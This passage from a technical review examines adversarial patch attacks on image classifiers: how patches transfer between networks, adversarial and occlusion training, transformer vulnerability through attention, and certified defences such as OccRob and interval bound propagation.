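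Pintor and colleagues applied the patches to 5,000 ImageNet images with random rotations and shifts. They count an attack as successful only if the image receives the target label, which is stricter than counting any error. The table gives results for 7 of the 15 networks they describe in detail.

| Network | Used to make the patches | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patched | Target label | Target among top ten labels |
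|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 92.6% |
| ResNet18 | yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 83.9% |
| AlexNet | yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 61.3% |
| Inception v3 | no | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 42.6% |
| GoogLeNet | no | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 48.2% |
| MobileNet | no | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | no | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% | 3.4% |

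The patches still cause many errors on networks that weren't used to make them, but they seldom produce the target label. GoogLeNet loses about 23 percentage points of accuracy, yet assigns the target label to only 9% of images. The patch often still raises the target's score, though usually not enough to make it the top label. The target is among GoogLeNet's ten most likely labels for almost half the images, whereas a class picked at random from the 1,000 would be among them about 1% of the time.

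The patch seems to give the adversarially trained ResNet-50 little of the intended evidence, though accuracy still falls by 15.5 points. Ordinary occlusion may cause some of that loss, since the patch covers 5% of the image. Pintor and colleagues also tested 127 networks with random patches of the same kind and found that the optimised patches did more damage overall.

### Current networks and noisy images

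These ready-made patches are much less effective against newer classifiers. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied them to ten networks and found that they lowered the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B/16 only from 85.1% to 82.7%. This small drop is weak evidence of the transformer's worst case. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison runs, square patches with a fifth of the area, fitted to each image, fooled it on 82% of images.

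*Vision Transformers* (2025) also describes patches for images of people that made vision transformers miss the person in 40% to more than 99% of images, depending on the model. An attack success rate for a current classifier therefore means little unless the report also names the networks the patch was made on.

Kumar and Agarwal also combined the patches with the kind of image noise a poor camera or faulty transmission might produce. They tested three types at a fixed, fairly mild strength. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, reduced accuracy most on nine of the ten networks.

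| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patch | Accuracy, patch and impulse noise | Target label, patch | Target label, patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 1.6% | 46.1% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 12.5% | 7.0% | 30.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 62.8% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7% | 83.7% | 66.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

Kumar and Agarwal conclude that testing patches on clean images understates the danger. The accuracy figures alone don't establish this, because there is no test with noise but no patch. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 60.9% with the patch alone to 12.5% with both the patch and noise, but noise alone might have reduced it almost as far.

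The target labels are better evidence. Each of the ten patches has a different target, and each image gets only one label, so even if noise alone pushed every image into one of those ten classes, the average rate per target would be 10%. On ResNet-50, the rate rises from 7.0% with the patch alone to 30.3% with noise added, which is more than the 17.0% obtained by adding that 10% maximum to the patch's own rate.

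A likely reason is that the noise removes evidence for the correct class while the patch adds evidence for the target. If a patch raises the toaster logit to 5 on an image where "dog" scores 6, the label stays "dog". If noise then lowers the dog logit to 4, the label becomes "toaster", although neither change would have produced that label alone.

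## Does robustness to occlusion protect against adversarial patches?

Training a classifier on partly covered images helps it handle missing information, but gives it little protection against patches that an attacker optimises against that classifier. In the most direct test of this, Rao and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-20, in three ways and attacked all three versions with the same adversarial patches.

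The first version saw only ordinary images. The second also saw patches of random pixel values at random positions. The third went through adversarial training, in which the training program attacks the network as it learns and teaches it the right label for the attacked images:

min_w { E[ max_{m,z} L(x', y; w) ] + E[ L(x, y; w) ] }

In this formula, w is the network's weights, y the correct label, L the cross-entropy loss, x a clean image, and x' the same image with fill z at the position given by mask m. The inner maximum is the attack. Rao's team used 25 gradient steps for it and let the patch move. The outer minimum is ordinary training, on half clean and half patched images. Training on occlusions replaces the inner maximum with a random draw, so the network learns to handle a typical patch but may never be trained on one that causes a high loss.

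The final attack again placed its 8-by-8-pixel patches, which cover 6.25% of the image, outside the central 10 by 10 pixels. It used 33 restarts per image, 30 with 100 gradient steps and 3 with 1,000, and an image counted as misclassified if any restart succeeded. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified.

| Training | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, attacked | Traffic signs, clean | Traffic signs, attacked |
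|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Random patches | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial patches | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

Training on random patches slightly reduced the error on clean images in both datasets. It made almost no difference under attack on CIFAR10, and classifiers trained this way still misclassified four in five attacked images of German traffic signs. Adversarial training protected far better against attacks and did not reduce accuracy on clean images.

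### Why random patches helped only on signs

The CIFAR10 result hides a real but weak effect. Rao's team also attacked with three restarts at random positions, without moving the patch, and varied the number of gradient steps:

| Training, CIFAR10 | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Random patches | 54.7% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 97.5% |

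Training on random patches appears to cut the error almost by half when the attack runs for 10 steps, but the benefit nearly disappears at 1,000 steps. The training made harmful patches harder to find but did not eliminate them.

Traffic signs are harder to attack than CIFAR10 images. With the patch fixed near the top left corner, the full attack defeated the ordinary network on 99.9% of CIFAR10 images but only 12.5% of signs. This suggests that an attacker can place the patch almost anywhere on a CIFAR10 image but must find a good position on a sign. A modest gain in robustness would then protect some signs. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment isolated the cause.

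Rao's team trained one network on adversarial patches that always sat in the same place. When the attack could move the patch, this network misclassified 93.9% of signs, compared with 79.9% after training on random patches. On CIFAR10, training on fixed-position adversarial patches did better, with an error rate of 85.1% compared with 99.9% for random patches. Training on varied patch positions seems to matter more for signs, while training on adversarial content seems to matter more for CIFAR10.

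The best use of computing time in training likewise differed between the datasets. On CIFAR10, training with 50 gradient steps at a random position instead of 25 steps with a moving patch lowered the error under the moving attack from 45.1% to 35.7%. On signs, the same change raised the error from 10.6% to 20.0%.

Training on patches fitted to single images also protected against universal patches. Under a universal patch for one target class, the ordinary CIFAR10 network had an error of 74.8%, while the adversarially trained one had an error of 9.1%, close to its clean error.

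### Training on rectangles, testing on glasses and stickers

A physical attacker may not use a square patch. Wu and colleagues trained networks on their rectangular occlusion attack, which uses a grey rectangle to choose a position and then optimises the rectangle's content. They tested the networks against three attacks not used in training: patterned eyeglass frames on faces, stickers on stop signs, and universal adversarial patches. They simulated all three digitally.

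They compared this with two established defences. One was adversarial training against small changes to every pixel, where the attack may change each colour value by at most ε on the 0 to 255 scale. The other was randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image (1,000 here) and returns the label the network gives most often.

The eyeglass frames covered 6.5% of a face image. All-pixel training left accuracy below 40% under strong attacks and reduced accuracy on clean faces to less than 70%. Smoothing did worse, with accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks. Training on rectangles gave much better protection. Wu and colleagues tried rectangles of 100 by 50 and 70 by 70 pixels, each about 10% of the image, and found little difference between them as long as the training attack took enough gradient steps.

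For stop signs, the rectangles covered about 5% of each 32-pixel-wide image. The table gives accuracy on a mixed set of clean signs and on 40 stop signs after 1,000 steps of the sticker attack. Both rectangle rows use the full position sweep and 30 gradient steps in training.

| Defence | All signs, clean | Stop signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 25.0% |
| All-pixel training, ε = 16 | 97.0% | 42.5% |
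| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Training on 10 × 5 rectangles | 95.6% | 82.5% |
| Training on 7 × 7 rectangles | 92.5% | 90.5% |

Training with either rectangle worked better than the older defences, but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean signs. The square's lead over the longer rectangle is less certain. With only 40 stop signs in the test, each one changes the result by 2.5 percentage points, and the square's result dropped to 79% when its training attack took 20 steps instead of 30.

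The universal patches show how far protection extends beyond the size used in training. For faces, where the training rectangles covered about 10% of the image, accuracy was as follows:

| Defence | 5% patch | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| All-pixel training, ε = 16 | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 62.0% | 36.3% | 33.8% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
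| Training on 100 × 50 rectangles | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Training on 70 × 70 rectangles | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |

The rectangle-trained networks held up against patches 1.5 times as large as those they had trained on, then failed quickly as patch size rose from 15% to 25%. Tests that stopped at 15% would have revealed almost no weakness. Against small patches, the two older defences were worse than no defence. On traffic signs, accuracy fell more gradually. After training on either 5% rectangle, it was about 90% with a 5% patch and 56% with a 25% patch, compared with 76% and 22% for the undefended network. All-pixel training did help on traffic signs, with accuracies of 87% and 41%.

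These accuracies aren't comparable with Rao and colleagues' error rates. Wu's team made each universal face patch from 27 images and placed it at random, whereas Rao's attack fitted the patch's content and position to each image, which is a much harder test. Rao and colleagues also make this point about the earlier work.

Each kind of training protects mainly against attacks similar to those it used. Training on rectangles also protected against other shapes, including triangles and a heart that covered 8% of the face, but not against faint changes across the whole image. When every colour value could change by up to 4, none of the rectangle-trained face networks kept more than 3.4% accuracy, while all-pixel training with ε = 16 kept 83.8%.

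### What Cutout improves

Many classifiers have had some occlusion training, though it wasn't intended as a defence. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) proposed blanking out a random square in every training image. This is a form of augmentation, which means altering training images at random so that the network doesn't just memorise them. When the square covers a dog's head, for example, the network has to learn from the legs and tail as well.

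The method centres the square on a random pixel, so part of the square can fall outside the image. DeVries and Taylor found this overhang critical to good results, and suggest that the network needs some examples with most of the image visible. For CIFAR10 they used squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which cover a quarter of the image when they fall entirely inside it. Because of the overhang, the average area covered is equivalent to 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, and a square in a corner can cover as little as 6%.

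Accuracy rose with square size up to a point, then fell below that of a network trained without squares. The best size was smaller for CIFAR100, at 8 by 8 pixels. Telling apart some of its 100 classes, such as maple and oak, takes fine detail, and a large square removes too much of it.

Cutout's gains are modest improvements in accuracy on ordinary, uncovered images. When added to standard augmentation, it reduced a ResNet18's error from 4.72% to 3.99% on CIFAR10 and from 22.46% to 21.96% on CIFAR100. DeVries and Taylor first tried covering the features to which the network responded most strongly, but they dropped that version because random squares worked just as well.

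Aiming the squares made no difference to clean accuracy but a large difference to resistance to adversarial patches. Training with Rao and colleagues' random patches, which resemble Cutout's squares but are smaller and filled with random values, left the CIFAR10 error under adversarial patches at 99.9%. Cutout may still help when mud or leaves cover part of an object. Defences that mask parts of an image before classifying it also train on masked images, because the classifier must be correct when those masks are applied.

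### Transformers with missing or damaged cells

Robustness to occlusion can also come from a network's design. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* tested classifiers on images with random cells blacked out. DeiT-small stayed far more accurate than ResNet50 with half the image gone, and the larger DeiT-B still labelled 37% of images correctly with 90% of the cells black.

The networks' internal values show a similar result. With half the cells black, the final features of DeiT-B had an average correlation of 0.77 with those for the full image, where 1 would mean no change in pattern. For ResNet50, the correlation was 0.13.

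Model design may not fully explain this gap. DeiT trains with heavy augmentation, while the same study's table on other kinds of image damage lists its ResNet50 as trained without it. Training alone can change the result. *MixPro* (2023), which combines training images through masks, improved DeiT-small's accuracy at every level of blacked-out cells tested. Missingness bias may also widen the gap, because black cells misled Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 more than their transformer.

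Gu and colleagues removed the difference in training by using the same recipe for ResNets and transformers of similar size. They then damaged random cells with 15 kinds of natural corruption at full strength. Separately, they optimised the content of a few cells to make the network under test misclassify the image. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified after these changes, counting only images that both networks in a pair had originally classified correctly.

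| Network | 32 cells corrupted | 96 corrupted | All 196 corrupted | 1 adversarial cell | 2 adversarial | 4 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.7% | 18.2% | 49.8% | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% |
| DeiT-small | 1.8% | 7.4% | 38.9% | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | 6.8% | 31.6% | 61.3% | 39.4% | 73.8% | 96.1% |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4% | 14.6% | 55.9% | 63.3% | 95.8% | 100% |

In every column, the transformers did better with natural damage and worse with adversarial content. Corrupting about half the cells fooled DeiT-small on 7.4% of images, while a single adversarial cell covering half a percent of the image fooled it on 61.5%. The transformer's advantage is far smaller under natural damage than under black cells, possibly because of the matched training or because a corrupted cell still shows some of the picture.

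### How attention could explain both results

A transformer combines information from different cells through attention. In each layer, the new value for cell i is a weighted sum of the previous values of all the cells:

new x_i = Σ_j α_ij · x_j, with α_ij = exp(Z_ij) / Σ_k exp(Z_ik)

The score Z_ij measures how well cell j's content matches cell i's query, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. These attention weights depend on the image's content, unlike the learned weights of a convolutional layer, which are the same for every image.

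DeiT-small has 197 entries in this sum, one for each cell and one extra that produces the label. If all the scores are zero, each entry has a weight of 0.5%. If natural damage lowers one cell's score to −3, its weight falls to 0.03% and the damage hardly spreads. But if an attacker finds content that raises the score to 8, that cell's weight rises to 94%, leaving 6% for all the other entries. The same mechanism can therefore make the model robust to natural damage and vulnerable to adversarial patches.

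Gu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On DeiT-small, the attacked cell held 1.98% of the total gradient, about four times its share of the image's area, compared with 0.42% on ResNet50. Gradients alone are weak evidence. Results from Mixer, a network that cuts images into the same cells but has no attention, are more telling. One adversarial cell fooled it on about 31% of images, a rate similar to ResNet50's. Swin, a transformer that applies attention only within local regions, was also about as robust as the convolutional networks.

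Gu's team then divided the attention scores by a temperature T greater than 1. In the example, T = 2 reduces the score of 8 to 4, and the attacked cell's weight drops from 94% to 22%. The change made the transformers harder to fool and rarely reduced their clean accuracy. But an attacker who knows about it might find a way around it, for instance by raising the scores further.

Attacks that target attention can do more damage than attacks that target only the classification loss. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) selects the cell that receives the most attention from the other cells in the fifth layer, then optimises its content to increase both the loss and the attention on that cell. ResNets have no attention weights, so for them it chooses the position with a gradient map.

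With one cell under attack, DeiT-small's accuracy was 16.3 percentage points below ResNet-50's. It was 3.4 points above ResNet-50's on clean images, and 18.7 points above when the attacker could change every pixel, but only slightly. Which type of network was more accurate also depended on how many pixels the attack altered within the cell, and by how much. Fu and colleagues used the networks' published versions, so their comparison doesn't control for training as Gu's does, but the two studies agree about concentrated attacks.

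*Give Me Your Attention* (2022) explains why earlier tests may have overestimated the robustness of transformers. It finds that the gradients of attention direct ordinary patch attacks away from the attention weights, which are the most vulnerable part of the model. Gu and colleagues used an ordinary attack, so the true success rate against DeiT-small may be higher than 61.5%.

### Which network was the patch made for?

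Some results point the other way. The ready-made patches that Kumar and Agarwal tested in April 2026 barely affected the transformer ViT-B/16 but did much more harm to ResNet-50. However, Pintor's team had optimised them on three convolutional networks, one of them a close relative of ResNet-50, so the test gives little evidence of how well ViT-B/16 would resist a patch made for a transformer. Testing patches optimised on ViT-B/16 against both networks would show how much of the gap comes from the networks used to make the patches.

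*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* also reports that transformers resist adversarial patches better, but it used universal patches. Gu and colleagues decided against universal patches because they rarely succeed when limited to one cell, so they can't expose a weakness that only a patch fitted to the image can exploit.

Alignment with the grid also matters. Shifting Gu's finished patches by one pixel made them almost useless, but after a shift of exactly one cell they still fooled DeiT-small on 8.4% of images, compared with 0.3% for ResNet50. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) treats this need for alignment as a serious obstacle to real-world attacks, where nobody can place a sticker to the exact pixel. But it gives only partial protection, because DeiT-small was still easier to fool than its ResNet counterpart when Gu and colleagues optimised patches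 at random positions.

Gupta and colleagues' random-search runs provide the most informative recent comparison. They optimized a square patch separately for each image and network, and succeeded about equally often on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The results show neither the transformer's large lead under transferred patches nor its large deficit in Gu's single-cell test. The patches covered 1% or 2% of the image, about two or four times as much as one cell, which leaves less room for a difference between the networks. The search also used only the networks' outputs, so it could not target attention directly.

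## Can the lowest confidence be proved rather than searched for?

A successful attack proves that a harmful patch exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better attack might succeed. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested Local Gradients Smoothing, a defence that dims the parts of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. With 42-pixel patches in the corners of ImageNet photographs, the defended network labelled 78% of images correctly under an ordinary gradient attack, but only 14% when the attack took the smoothing into account.

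A proof avoids this problem by covering every image that the threat model allows, including those that no attack has tried.

### When a sweep is already a proof

If the patch has one fixed fill and moves only in whole pixels, a full sweep tests every image the threat model allows, so the lowest confidence it records is a proved minimum. A sweep with a stride of 2 doesn't prove a minimum, because confidence could be lower at the positions it skips.

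The same method works for a short list of fills. Testing a 50-pixel square at every position on a 224-pixel image takes 30,625 forward passes with one fill and 7.84 million with all 256 levels of grey, which is slow but possible. If the patch can have any content, there are soon too many images to check. A 2 by 2 patch on a 28 by 28 greyscale image can produce about 3 trillion images, and a 5 by 5 patch has about 10^60 possible fills at each position.

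If the patch's position can be any real number, there are infinitely many images even with a single fill. This matters in practice because a sticker on a road sign won't line up with the camera's pixels. Testing positions a tenth of a pixel apart would still leave gaps, so a proof has to cover whole ranges of positions.

### Making the patch part of the network

Guo and colleagues built a tool, OccRob, to do this. It adds four layers in front of the classifier, which take the patch's position, size and fill as inputs and output the patched image. The added layers use only weighted sums and the ReLU function, max(0, v), which the classifier also uses, so existing verification software can check the combined network.

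Suppose the patch is h pixels high and its top row is at position a, which need not be a whole number. For each image row i, the first layer calculates how far the row lies above the patch, max(0, a − i), and how far below it, max(0, i − (a + h − 1)). The second layer subtracts both distances from 1 to get the row's coverage r_i, with negative results set to zero. The same layers calculate a coverage c_j for each column. The third layer combines them into a coverage for each pixel:

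s_ij = max(0, r_i + c_j − 1)

The fourth layer moves each pixel's value a fraction s_ij of the way towards the fill value. The table shows how the layers process the earlier four-pixel example, first with the black one-pixel patch exactly on the top right pixel and then with the patch half a pixel lower. The original pixel values are 0.40 and 0.60 in the top row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the bottom row.

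| | Patch at row 1, column 2 | Patch at row 1.5, column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of top and bottom rows | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Coverage of left and right columns | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Coverage of top pixels | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 |
| Coverage of bottom pixels | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Patched top row | 0.40, 0 | 0.40, 0.30 |
| Patched bottom row | 0.55, 0.72 | 0.55, 0.36 |

If the patch has a single fixed colour, only its two position coordinates vary. If the covered pixels can each change by a bounded amount, each one adds another input, or three in a colour image.

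OccRob then passes the combined network to a solver called Marabou, which looks for allowed inputs that make a wrong class score at least as high as the correct one. Each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once the solver assumes one of these cases for every ReLU, the network is linear, and the problem becomes a set of linear inequalities that standard methods can solve. A network with 600 ReLUs has 2^600 combinations of cases, but the solver can rule out huge numbers of them at once. Ruling out all of them proves that no allowed patch changes the label, and any solution the solver finds is a patch that does.

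To save time, Guo and colleagues split the range of positions into smaller rectangles and check the most likely wrong labels first. On a traffic-sign network, splitting the positions made verification up to 8 times faster for images with no harmful patch and up to 24 times faster for the others. A solver given the same problem without the added layers timed out on 76% of queries for a network with 600 ReLUs, compared with 1.4% for OccRob.

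The coverage formula underestimates coverage when the patch is shifted by a fraction of a pixel both vertically and horizontally. If a one-pixel patch sits at row 1.5 and column 1.5, each row and column it touches has a coverage of 0.5. The formula then gives each pixel a coverage of 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the patch disappears. A real patch there would cover a quarter of each of these pixels. Multiplying the row and column coverages would give the correct result, but Marabou can't handle the multiplication. The error matters less for larger patches. A 5 by 5 patch shifted by half a pixel in both directions loses only a quarter of a pixel of coverage at each corner, for a total of one pixel out of 25. Even so, OccRob's guarantee at these positions covers a slightly weaker patch than a real one.

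### How patch size changed the proved results

Guo and colleagues tested fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The table gives the number of images with a harmful patch for a 600-ReLU network trained on MNIST digits and a 343-ReLU network trained on seven kinds of German traffic sign. The fill could change each covered pixel independently by up to the limit shown, on a scale from 0 to 1.

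| Largest change per pixel | MNIST, 2 × 2 | MNIST, 5 × 5 | Signs, 2 × 2 | Signs, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 8 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| 0.10 | 3 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 8 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| 0.20 | 4 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| 0.30 | 4 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 11 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| 0.40 | 6 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 14 of 21 | 19 of 21 |

On MNIST, enlarging the patch made little difference when the changes were faint but a large difference when they were strong. At a limit of 0.40, it raised the count from 6 to 22. The 5 by 5 patch covers only 3.2% of the image, but it lets the attacker adjust 25 pixels instead of 4. On traffic signs, the count had less room to rise and went from 14 to 19 of 21.

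Larger patches also took longer to verify. At a limit of 0.40, proving that an MNIST image had no harmful patch took an average of 127 seconds for the smaller patch and 340 seconds for the larger one, on a 32-core computer. Each query timed out after 60 seconds. On MNIST, no queries timed out for the smaller patch, but 7.3% did for the larger one. On traffic signs, at most 0.14% of queries timed out at either size.

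Every image counted as having a harmful patch comes with an example of one, so timeouts can only make that count too low. The remaining images are all listed as robust, even in tests where queries timed out, so some of them may lack a complete proof. This matters most for the largest MNIST network, which has 1,100 ReLUs. With the 5 by 5 patch and a limit of 0.40, OccRob found harmful patches on only 6 of 30 images, but 15% of its queries timed out. These networks are also tiny compared with a ResNet-50, which applies ReLUs to millions of values for each image.

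### Where the difficulty comes from

Guo and colleagues also claim that the occlusion problem is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast method. Here a proposed solution is a harmful patch, which takes one forward pass to check.

Their appendix fixes the patch's size and colour and varies only its two coordinates. If the coordinates had to be whole numbers, testing every position would quickly prove the lowest confidence. Any difficulty in this version must therefore come from allowing positions between pixels.

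But the appendix doesn't establish that difficulty. It shows that the occlusion problem is a special case of a general question about ReLU networks that is known to be NP-complete, and a special case can be much easier than the general problem. A valid proof would have to show how to rewrite every instance of some hard problem as an occlusion problem.

Two free coordinates also seem insufficient to make the problem computationally hard unless the network is deep. Within a small range of positions, each ReLU in the classifier's first layer switches between its two cases along a straight line. With 200 ReLUs, the lines divide the range into at most 20,101 pieces, and each further layer can divide those pieces again. For a fixed number of layers, the number of pieces grows only as a power of the layer width, so the problem can become hard only if the number of layers grows too.

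Goyal and Dutta's June 2026 results give a sounder argument for binarised networks, in which every hidden neuron outputs +1 if its weighted sum is at least zero and −1 otherwise. They prove that the problem is NP-complete when the attacker can choose each covered pixel separately. Their proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Each pixel represents one variable, bright for true and dark for false, and the network is built to evaluate the formula. It outputs −1 on the original image and +1 on any image whose pixels make the formula true, so finding a patch that changes the label means finding values that make the formula true.

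In this construction, the patch covers the whole image, so the result doesn't show that small patches are hard, and for a fixed patch size they aren't. The difficulty comes from the number of pixels the attacker can choose independently. If a patch covers 4 pixels and the first hidden layer has 100 neurons, those neurons can produce at most about 4.1 million different patterns of +1 and −1. The rest of the network depends only on the pattern, so a computer could check them all. With 25 pixels, the limit is above 10^23.

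### Testing every colour with a few forward passes

Goyal and Dutta show that the problem becomes easy for binarised networks when the patch has a single colour and sits at a whole-pixel position. At a given position, each first-layer neuron receives a weighted sum of the form uc + v, where c is the colour and u and v are constants. As the colour changes, the sum crosses zero at most once, at c = −v/u, so 100 neurons create at most 100 breakpoints. Between neighbouring breakpoints, no first-layer output changes, so the network's final output stays the same and one test covers every colour in the interval.

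Their example has a six-pixel image, a 2 by 2 patch and four classes. The first layer has two neurons with sums of 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, so the breakpoints are −1 and −1.5. Following their weights through the network gives these results:

| Patch colour c | First-layer outputs | Logits | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.5 | −1, −1 | 0, −2, 2, 0 | third |
| From −1.5 to just below −1 | −1, +1 | 2, 0, 0, −2 | first |
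| −1 or above | +1, +1 | 0, −2, 2, 0 | third |

The paper's table contains an arithmetic mistake and gives the first class for all colours below −1. The unpatched image belongs to the third class, so only a narrow band of colours changes the label. A tester who tried only −2 and 0 would miss it. Because the logits are constant within each interval, the method also gives the exact lowest confidence, which is 0.10 in that band and 0.78 elsewhere.

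The published procedure needs two small corrections. It tests colours of any value, including negative ones, which no real pixel can have. In the example, it would report a failure that no patch could cause at this position. It also tests most intervals only at their lower end. A neuron that switches from +1 to −1 as the colour rises still outputs +1 at the breakpoint itself, so the test misses its behaviour above that point. Testing every breakpoint, one colour between each neighbouring pair, and one beyond each end would fix this. With 100 first-layer neurons and the 729 positions of a 2 by 2 patch on an MNIST image, this takes at most 146,529 forward passes.

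The method doesn't carry over directly to ordinary networks because a ReLU passes on the size of its input as well as its sign. The outputs therefore keep changing between breakpoints, and later layers can create new breakpoints.

### From a proved label to a proved confidence

A guarantee about the label gives little information about confidence, because the correct class may be only barely ahead of the others. To guarantee confidence, a proof must also put a lower limit on that lead.

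Let d_j be the logit margin over rival class j. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the correct class's logit gives

p = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j))

Raising any margin makes its exponential smaller and the confidence higher. So if a proof shows that each margin d_j is at least m_j for every allowed patch, then the worst-case confidence is at least

1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j))

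With ten classes and every margin at least 2, the sum is 9 × 0.135 = 1.22, and the guaranteed confidence is only 0.45. More classes make the guarantee weaker:

| Every margin is at least | Guaranteed confidence, 10 classes | Guaranteed confidence, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 4.4 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 9.1 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

A tool like OccRob could supply these margins with a small change to its query. The new query would test whether a rival class's score can come within m_j of the correct class's score, rather than whether it can reach it. Repeating the query with different values of m_j would locate the smallest margin as precisely as needed.

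The bound can be too pessimistic when different rivals are closest at different positions. Suppose the rivals are cat and toaster. At one position the margins are 1 over cat and 8 over toaster, and at another they are 8 and 1. The confidence is 0.73 at both positions. Taking the smallest margin for each rival gives 1 and 1, which guarantees only 0.58. Calculating the bound separately for each position and then taking the lowest result gives 0.73.

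### Interval bounds for arbitrary content

Chiang and colleagues used interval bound propagation, a faster but less exact method, to prove margins for patches with arbitrary content. It tracks the range of values that each neuron could take, instead of following individual images through the network.

For one patch position, every covered pixel starts with the range from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its known value. A layer that calculates weighted sums transforms the midpoint μ and half-width ρ of each range as follows:

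new μ = Σ_i w_i μ_i + b, new ρ = Σ_i |w_i| ρ_i

Here w_i are the weights and b is a constant. A ReLU is applied to both ends of the range. At the last layer, subtracting a rival class's highest possible logit from the correct class's lowest possible logit gives a lower bound on the margin between them. If this bound is positive for every rival at every position, no patch can change the label.

The bounds are loose because the method bounds each neuron separately, even though neurons depend on the same pixels. Suppose a patch covers one pixel with value p between 0 and 1, two neurons both output p, and the margin is 0.5 plus the first output minus the second. The outputs cancel, so the true margin is always 0.5. Interval bounds allow the first output to be 0 while the second is 1, which gives a margin of −0.5, so the proof fails.

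A larger patch makes the lower bound looser. If every covered pixel has its own pair of neurons like this, the true margin stays at 0.5, but the lower bound falls to −3.5 for a 2 by 2 patch and −24.5 for a 5 by 5 patch. Further layers loosen the bound in the same way.

Chiang and colleagues therefore trained networks to have tight bounds. In place of the usual loss, they used the cross-entropy loss of the worst-case margins, which works out as

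ln(1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j))

This is the negative logarithm of the guaranteed confidence derived above, so the training directly raises the confidence that the bounds can prove. The table shows results averaged over three small networks. Apart from sampling error, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the last two columns, because the attack can miss harmful patches and the proof can fail even when no harmful patch exists.

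| Dataset and patch | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 2 | 98.5% | 93.9% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 92.9% | 66.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR10, 2 × 2 | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR10, 5 × 5 | 33.9% | 29.1% | 24.9% |

After this training, the bounds are fairly tight, with accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differing by 2 to 4 percentage points. But training for the larger patch reduces clean accuracy more. A larger network reached a certified accuracy of 30.3% on CIFAR10 with the 5 by 5 patch, but labelled only 47.8% of clean images correctly. The same design labels about 89% correctly with ordinary training.

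A guarantee for a square patch also covers any shape that fits inside the square. A long line with the same number of pixels doesn't fit, so it needs its own check. On MNIST, a network trained against 25-pixel squares had a certified accuracy of 59.7% for squares and 32.4% for lines.

### Thousands of positions

A 2 by 2 patch fits in 961 places on a CIFAR10 image, and each place needs its own set of bounds. Checking them all and using the lowest margin keeps the bounds just as tight but takes time, especially when the training program has to repeat the check for every image.

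Chiang and colleagues found that training a small CIFAR10 network on all patch positions took 56 hours of processor time, while training on ten random positions per image took less than one hour. Using ten positions lowered certified accuracy from 39.9% to 35.6%, but the final guarantee is just as strong because they still check every position when testing the network.

They also tried merging the ranges for 16 neighbouring positions after the first layer. This loosens the bounds, because the merged range has to include the most extreme values from any of those positions. On MNIST, it reduced training time by 35% and certified accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. They concluded that their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet, and *PatchCleanser* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for large networks and high-resolution images. Later defences avoid these bounds by masking parts of the image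 and comparing or combining predictions.

Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, speed up the check by reusing proofs across patch positions. They first prove that the network gives the right label for every value inside a box of neuron outputs at an intermediate layer. If the range of outputs for a new patch position falls inside that box, the label is already proved correct, and the program can skip the remaining layers.

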